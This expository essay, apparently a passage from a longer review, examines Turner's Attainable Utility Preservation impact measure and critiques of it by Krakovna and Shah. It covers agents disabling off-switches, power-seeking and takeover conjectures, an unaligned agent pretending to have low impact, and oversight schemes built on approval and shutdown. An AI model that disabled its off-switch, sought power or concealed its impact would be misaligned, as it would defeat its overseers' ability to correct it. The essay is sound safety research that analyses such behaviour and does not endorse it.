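Turner tried the formula on the off-switch grid. The agent disabled the switch only when λ was 0.125 or less, whereas the simple AUP agent without planning had done so at any λ up to 1. Krakovna thought this was far too little testing. An agent that never does anything would also pass, so the test can't show whether the agent is useful.

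### Why would this protect anyone else?

Krakovna objected to the choice of goal. The agent's reward is usually a poor approximation of what people want, and if it were a good one, nobody would need an impact measure. Random goals might at least cover some of the outcomes that people care about. Shah spelled out a version of the objection in four steps:

1. An event's impact on a person, in Turner's sense, is the change in that person's ability to get what they want.
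2. To prevent catastrophe, a penalty must therefore discourage the agent from changing what people are able to do.
3. The agent's reward differs from what people want, or there would be no problem to solve.
4. Own-reward AUP restrains the agent's pursuit of its own reward. Why should that keep people able to pursue theirs?

Turner answered with the conjecture that agents take power from people to serve their own goals. If so, an agent that gains nothing by becoming better able to achieve its own goal has no reason to take power. Shah argued that if the agent's power stays low, everyone else can pursue their goals about as well as they could without the agent. He thought that keeping an agent's power low would probably work, but he doubted that own-reward AUP would keep it low unless the penalty was so strong that the agent did nothing.

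Krakovna questioned the conjecture itself, arguing that pandemics, accidental nuclear war and extreme climate change could devastate humanity without anyone taking over the world, and that a superintelligent AI could trigger them fairly easily. She imagined an AI that earns reward for designing new viruses in a laboratory. If it accidentally let one escape, most people could die, but the escape wouldn't help it design more. Own-reward AUP would penalise the AI for reading biology textbooks, which make it better at its job, but not for causing the pandemic.

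Containment takes time and equipment, so an AI that earns reward only for its designs does best by skipping it. Its optimal policy is dangerous simply because the reward omits human life. This answers a defender who could object that the conjecture concerns incentives and not accidents. The conjecture can still hold despite such cases, since Turner wrote only that unaligned goals *tend* to work through power. They are a bigger problem for his inference, because the agent causes a catastrophe without gaining power. Turner acknowledged Krakovna's intuitions in a footnote to his estimate of the conjecture's probability.

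Own-reward AUP also ignores ordinary side effects. A robot that breaks a vase on its way across a room doesn't become better at crossing rooms, so it receives no penalty for the vase. Krakovna argued that this variant could not avoid side effects even in principle. She found it misleading that the series reported SafeLife results from a different version of AUP and then recommended the own-reward version.

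Turner agreed that own-reward AUP would do badly in SafeLife and called it wildly inappropriate for that class of problems. He intended it for superintelligent systems, where he thought power-seeking might be the main danger. He suggested that such a system would avoid breaking vases to stay out of trouble, as long as people still had power over it. Using different variants for different problems is coherent, but it leaves the variant meant for the most dangerous agents with almost no experimental support.

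### Can an agent pursue a goal without getting better at it?

Shah also doubted that the idea behind own-reward AUP made sense, because it relies on a distinction between optimising for something and becoming more able to optimise for it. Optimising for something means acting over time to maximise it, which includes putting yourself in a position to get more of it later. The only difference Shah could find was reward that the agent collects immediately, and an agent limited to that would be too short-sighted to be useful.

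Turner replied with the example of a factory boss who asks Shah to make a lot of paperclips this month, but threatens to fire him if he increases production capacity or upgrades the machines. Shah can still plan ahead and prevent problems. Turner also compared an agent that makes ten paperclips a day with one that has taken over the planet and could make millions, but still makes ten a day. He considered this distinction between output and ability a natural one.

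Shah answered that the factory example works because the boss has named particular things that Shah already understands. Even then, he was unsure whether repairing a broken machine, making the staff work longer hours or finding better steel would count. He also asked what it would mean to optimise for curing cancer without becoming more able to cure it. Turner called these good questions and said he still had an intuition that the idea had some merit.

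Shah supported his doubt with algebra for a world without chance events, where reward depends only on the state and some action is always better than doing nothing. In that world, the fraction in Turner's formula always equals 1/γ along the optimal path, just as 2/1.8 equals 1/0.9 in the example above. The penalty is therefore λ/γ at every step, whether the agent's best plan is to conquer the planet or to stack pallets efficiently. Shah got an infinite total because he added up these penalties without discounting. The total is finite with discounting, but his main objection, that a penalty on power should depend on how much power the plan involves, still holds.

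He then replaced the denominator with a constant and assumed that nothing in the world changes while the agent does nothing. Under these assumptions, the formula penalises the agent for reaching states in proportion to how good they are for its own goal. Shah compared this to satisficing, in which an agent settles for a good enough result.

Turner defended the concept separately from the formulas. It relies on what people would intuitively recognise as a gain in power, and Shah thought this made it somewhat less independent of humans. An optimal agent that predicts everything perfectly never sees its own prospects improve, because it foresaw its future wealth from the start. To describe that wealth as a gain in power, Turner had to refer to opportunities that someone of roughly human intelligence could notice and exploit. Shah replied that "don't gain power" is then like "be nice" and "preserve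 human autonomy", which also require the AI to know something about humans.

Turner maintained that the concept has nothing to do with human *values* in particular. He could be right even if a penalty on power needs a model of people, because knowing what a person could do with a fortune is different from knowing what they would want it for. Shah granted that there was more hope of defining power than niceness without reference to humans. After a private discussion, Turner said he was making the narrow claim that the concept is correct, which is only mild evidence that an implementation will work for a superintelligent agent.

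Krakovna proposed a test to distinguish a restrained agent from a useless one. The agent can put a strawberry on a plate without taking over the world, put it there while taking over the world, or do nothing. She wanted to see an own-reward AUP agent take the first option, but suspected that it would instead switch between taking over and doing nothing as λ changed.

Turner's plan to lower λ gradually until the agent does something useful depends on the same point. It avoids catastrophe if the penalty for catastrophic plans is, say, ten times the penalty for reasonable ones. That gap is hard to get in Shah's simplified world, where the penalty is proportional to the share of the available gain that the agent takes. At any given step, the penalty for a full grab for power is at least ten times the penalty for a modest action only if the modest action takes a tenth of the gain or less.

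### Turner's confidence and his later views

At the end of the series, Turner gave the conjecture a 70% chance of being true and, if it is true, an 85% chance that the concept prevents catastrophe. Together, these imply about a 60% chance that the conjecture is true and the concept prevents catastrophe. He gave only a 25% chance that a simple closed-form solution to avoiding catastrophe exists, and he told one commenter that he did not consider his final formula safe for an artificial general intelligence.

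By 2021 Turner was less enthusiastic about using impact measures on such systems at all. On AXRP he compared the permitted level of impact to a knob, and predicted that competing firms would turn it up until one of them went too far. He had also come to think that maximising an objective was the wrong way to think about producing the kinds of alignment people want. In his thesis a year later, he still expected most formal objectives to give a highly intelligent AI a reason to take over the world, and wrote that he had no approach that "reliably prevents AI agents from seeking power".

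The thesis also describes a scenario in which researchers reward agents for completing tasks, and the agents come to pursue learned objectives of their own, such as staying switched on and gathering resources. Own-reward AUP measures how much better an agent becomes at earning the reward its designers wrote, so an agent pursuing something else can become much better at that without a matching penalty.

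Turner later added a warning to posts in *Reframing Impact*. The posts treat reward functions as specifying an agent's goals, which he now calls a misconception that can seriously damage a reader's understanding of how AI works. He now thinks a reward signal is often more like a learning rate for each piece of training data. It shapes the circuits inside a network without becoming the network's goal. The equations still apply to a system that explicitly searches for the plan with the highest reward. For a trained network, subtracting a penalty from the reward changes which behaviour the training reinforces. A conjecture about optimal policies doesn't establish whether the finished network will avoid power, because that depends on what the network learned.

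## Can a penalty be free of values, safe and useful at once?

Rohin Shah also had a broader doubt that did not depend on the details of AUP. In comments on Turner's 2018 posts, he named three properties that he thought were hard to combine in one impact measure:

1. Objectivity: the measure does not depend on human values.
2. Safety: it rules out every catastrophic plan.
3. Usefulness: the agent can still do worthwhile work.

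A penalty can have any two of these properties. Shah's constant penalty of 1.01 is value-free and safe but not useful, because the agent never acts. A penalty of zero is value-free and lets the agent do useful work, but it isn't safe because it rules out nothing. An accurate model of human values would be safe and useful but not value-free.

Shah believed that no measure could be free of values, safe and useful at once, but he wrote that he "certainly" hadn't proven it and that his argument wasn't strong enough for everyone to accept. He still wanted anyone proposing a measure to explain why the argument failed in their case.

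Turner thought people should be very careful about claims that cover every possible measure. It is easy to confuse "it can't be done" with "I don't see how to do it", and he had spent only two months on AUP. He asked critics to describe a terrible outcome with low objective impact, and said he had yet to see one. This didn't reassure Shah, who expected a measure that fails to capture the concept behind it to have failures nobody had thought of yet. Shah's standard is hard to meet, but it suits a safety device for an agent that may be better than its designers at finding loopholes.

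### Go and elder care

Shah's first example was AlphaGo, the DeepMind program that beat the best human players at Go. If people had cared enormously about human superiority at games, AlphaGo would have been a catastrophe, even though the program and its matches would have been physically the same. A measure with no information about values can't distinguish that world from ours, so it has to either permit a catastrophe there or forbid a harmless program here.

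Turner first replied that AlphaGo arguably had a minuscule objective impact, and Shah answered that this was his point. Turner's later, better reply was that an agent can beat people at Go and still leave them able to beat it, for example by switching it off. Losing once would be catastrophic only for someone whose goals would be permanently ruined by a single defeat, and Turner thought human goals were not like that. Shah agreed this was probably a safe assumption.

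Another commenter suggested that people might have such a goal: that an AI should never cause extreme suffering, even in a simulation. Turner granted that AUP does nothing about suffering inside the agent's own computations, which he considered a separate problem. But he doubted that the goal takes the form of "never", because extreme suffering has already happened and people still want less of it. This defence, like his argument from power, relies on a claim about human values.

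Shah's second example was the task of designing an elder-care robot. He was responding to Turner, who thought AUP only ruled out certain methods and had written that nobody had yet named a goal it couldn't pursue in a low-impact way. Shah tentatively claimed that AUP either couldn't design the robot with low impact or, if it could, would also permit a catastrophic plan for some other goal. One of his reasons was that the design might help people work out how to build a dangerous AI.

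A third commenter raised the more ambitious work that people want from AI, such as helping them negotiate agreements, improve institutions and keep control of a world that AI is changing faster and faster. Success would change the world a great deal, so the commenter asked why the terrible outcomes should have more objective impact than the intended ones. Turner answered that limits on each agent could slow the changes down. He added that low-impact agents might serve as technical advisers and help people solve the rest of alignment, although he admitted that using their advice would not itself be low impact. Such help would be valuable, but it is much less than the commenter wanted from AI.

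### Does approval bring values back in?

Turner also told Shah that AUP was value-agnostic by design but had "moderate value awareness via approval". An agent that has been switched off can't achieve any of its auxiliary goals, so an action that changes the chance of a shutdown changes all the agent's attainable utilities at once, and AUP penalises it. Turner suggested that people commit in advance to leaving the agent on unless they see it misbehave. The chance of a shutdown is then close to zero if the agent does nothing, and the main way to raise it is to do something people dislike.

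Adding a person with an off-switch to Turner's example of the paint bucket and the closet shows the effect. Without that person, the penalty for painting is 0.5 and the agent paints. Now suppose the person hates painted floors and is 50% likely to switch the agent off as soon as it has painted. The attainable utility of an unpainted floor still drops from 1 to 0, but those of the other three auxiliary goals now drop from 1 to 0.5. The average change is 0.625, which divided by the impact unit of 0.5 gives a penalty of 1.25. This is more than the agent can earn, so it doesn't paint. The same agent, with the same equation and auxiliary goals, would paint if nobody minded painted floors.

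This incentive has gaps. Turner noted that the agent would still do small bad things if it was practically sure that nobody would find out. Shah pointed out that even if an agent knew people wanted it to stop an asteroid, it couldn't do so, because approval doesn't remove the penalty for a large impact. He also worried that almost any action might make a shutdown slightly more likely, in which case the agent would do nothing. Turner thought this might be true and went back and forth on whether it was bad. Krakovna noted that an off-switch in a gridworld could be a supervisor's signal or just an obstacle. AUP leaves the switch alone either way, and an agent would need more information to know when to disable it.

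Shah then argued that if approval has only a weak effect, it doesn't answer his objection, and if it has a strong effect, AUP is a way of learning values and no longer an objective impact measure. He quoted Turner's own warning against basing a measure substantially on value learning, "the thing that maybe fails". Turner replied that "there is no value-learning input required."

Turner's claim was about the penalty's inputs, and it is right under his definition of value-agnostic, because the designers supply no preferences. The agent does need to predict whether someone will press a switch, but that is a prediction about behaviour, which people can check against what happens. The agent doesn't need to know why the person dislikes paint.

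Shah was also right about what makes the agent behave well. If the agent wrongly predicts that nobody will object to the paint, the penalty drops from 1.25 back to 0.5 and the agent paints the floor. The protection from approval depends on how well the agent predicts people's reactions, and Turner wanted a value-agnostic measure so that a mistake about people would not disable the penalty. Part of the penalty survives the mistake because the agent still can't get a clean floor afterwards, while a learned measure of "bad change" might fall to zero. But Turner can't use approval to show that a measure independent of values is both safe and useful.

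### The impact budget

People also rely on their values when they decide how much impact to allow. In the 2018 version of AUP, they start the agent with a small impact budget, raise it step by step and stop as soon as the agent is useful. Turner argued that this would keep the agent's impact from surprising anyone. An unaligned agent with a large budget might pretend to have little impact, but people would already have seen the same agent doing its best with a small budget.

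Nobody knows which new plans the next reduction in the penalty will allow until they try it. The researcher Abram Demski warned that greedy people were likely to abuse this approach. Turner agreed but kept it because he saw no value-free way to set the penalty level automatically.

Raising the budget also weakens the incentive from approval. Doubling it halves the penalty for painting in front of the person who hates it, from 1.25 to 0.625. If the agent collects its full reward of 1 before anyone reaches the switch, the reward for painting now exceeds the penalty.

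How heavily to weight the penalty depends on what the task is worth. In an example from the same debates, an agent can save time by kicking a bucket into a pool. If it is on its way to put out a fire at the far end, people would want it to kick the bucket, and the designers can allow this by setting a low weight. For an ordinary errand, they might want a high one. The weight is a single number, far simpler than a full account of human values, but somebody has to choose it by comparing the value of the task with the damage the agent might do. Turner suggested that people might have to keep raising the Go-playing agent's allowance until it played as well as they liked.

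### Turner's "choose two"

While he was still publishing *Reframing Impact*, Turner suggested a three-way conflict of his own in a comment on a post by Matthew Barnett about inner alignment. Inner alignment is the problem of getting a trained system to pursue the reward function used to train it.

Barnett argued that nobody can fully solve this problem without assumptions about human values. His example was a spacecraft that learns to land on pads that are all red and surrounded by flags. After training, it comes across a crater painted red. Nobody can tell from the training data whether the paint or the flags make something a landing pad. People would choose the flags, but only because of their own idea of what a landing pad is. One commenter objected that a reward function's code can contain rules that never come up in training, so a system that could read the code would have more information.

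Turner suggested, with low confidence, that designers of impact measures might have to choose two of three properties: large effects, no prescribed ontology, and few or no assumptions about values. An ontology is the set of categories, such as vases and people, into which a system divides the world. Turner thought AUP could produce small good effects without an ontology or information about values. He could also imagine an agent having large good effects and avoiding catastrophe if its designers gave it an ontology but assumed little about what people prefer.

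Barnett said he would be surprised if the second kind of agent were possible. He used "catastrophe" to mean something so bad that people would rather the system failed completely, and he didn't see how to separate acceptable failures from unacceptable ones without inferring people's values. Turner replied that people should be more careful about claiming something requires value-laden information, because reframing a problem can sometimes remove the need for it.

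In suggesting this, Turner concedes much of Shah's claim, since an AUP agent without an ontology or value assumptions would be limited to small effects. One researcher, commenting on the post *four ways an impact measure could help alignment*, likewise accepted that low-impact AGI "can't do really ambitious stuff", at least for now, but considered this irrelevant to the main appeal of impact measurement, the mathematics of power. Designers who want large effects need an ontology. If Krakovna's analysis of representations is right, the best categories already reflect which differences people care about, so choosing them brings in some information about values.

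### Krakovna's weaker standard

In 2019 Krakovna suspected that irrelevant factors such as air molecules might make it impossible for a measure to be both useful and truly value-agnostic. But she wrote that being value-agnostic did not seem very important in itself. In her view, an impact measure only had to be easier to design than a solution to general value learning. Designers could, for example, choose auxiliary goals that covered a broad sample of what people care about and rely on generalisation for the rest. She thought this was unlikely to be as hard as general value learning, although by 2021 she was less sure.

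Her main example was a method that Shah had helped to develop. Shah, Krasheninnikov and colleagues (2019), in *Preferences Implicit in the State of the World*, start from the fact that people have already arranged their surroundings to suit themselves. If a robot finds an unbroken vase in the middle of a room where a woman called Alice has been walking about, she probably took care not to break it.

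The algorithm considers every sequence of past actions τ that could have led to the state $s_0$ that the robot finds. It assumes that Alice usually chose better actions over worse ones, and looks for the reward parameters θ that make $s_0$ most likely:

$$\theta^*=\arg\max_\theta\,\ln\sum_{\tau\text{ ending in }s_0}p(\tau\mid\theta).$$

The robot then maximises a weighted sum of this inferred reward and the reward its designers specified. The researchers compared the method with relative reachability in small grids.

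| Test | Relative reachability | Inference from the initial state |
|---|---|---|
| Vase on the robot's path | Avoids it | Avoids it |
| Toy train crossing the room | Avoids breaking it | Avoids breaking it |
| Train that needs a new battery | Lets it stop | Delivers the battery |
| Vase that was never near Alice's route | Avoids it | Breaks it |

In the battery test, the designers reward the robot only for reaching a door. Relative reachability penalises using up the battery, because the robot can't replace it. The other method infers from a missing battery and a running train that Alice wants the train to run. An objective penalty on irreversible change can't distinguish the changes Alice wants from those she doesn't, which supports Shah's doubts about whether such a penalty can be useful.

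The last test supports Turner. Alice would never have passed the second vase, so its survival is not evidence of her preferences, and the algorithm gives it almost no weight. Relative reachability protects the vase without any evidence that anyone cares about it. The algorithm did avoid this vase when the researchers left Alice's starting point unknown, because it then considered routes that passed the vase. But Shah and colleagues note that the method would also fail to infer that people want oxygen in the atmosphere, because people didn't put it there.

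The 2019 method also assumed that the robot knew how its environment worked and had a hand-written list of relevant features. *Learning What To Do by Simulating the Past* (Lindner, Shah and colleagues, 2021) replaced both with learned models and reproduced particular skills in simulated physical environments from a single observed state. This makes the approach more practical, but reproducing a skill is a different problem from avoiding side effects.

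### AUP in 2025 and 2026

Recent work that builds on AUP relies more openly on human judgement. Overman and Bayati (2026), in *Calibrating Conservatism for Scalable Oversight*, keep the form of AUP's penalty but base it on overseers' evaluations. *An Approach to Hinton's Mother-Child Proposal* departs from AUP by putting a constraint on harm to the person in the AI's care ahead of the AI's own objective.

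Most of what humans specify in Nayebi's agent is in the parts other than AUP. The highest-ranked part gives the agent +1 for proposing an action and waiting for a person to answer "on" or "off", and −1 for acting alone or shutting itself down. Lower-ranked parts reward it for keeping the off-switch working and for telling the truth. The lowest-ranked part is the task reward, which for a language model could be an ordinary score learned from human feedback.

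Designers also have to set the weights. If task rewards lie between −1 and 1 and the smallest non-zero AUP penalty is 0.1, the weight on AUP must be more than 20 times the weight on the task for the agent never to accept an AUP penalty for the sake of its task. Turner's budget let people decide how much impact a task was worth, whereas Nayebi's agent asks a person to approve each action.

Nayebi's proof that this benefits people therefore assumes that the overseer is vigilant, answering "off" whenever the action looks worse than a shutdown, and that a shutdown is not harmful on average. He uses a simple case to show that an agent's acceptance of correction doesn't guarantee a good result by itself. In it, an action is worth −2 to people, a shutdown is worth −1, and the overseer always answers "on". The agent waits, tells the truth, receives permission and carries out the action.
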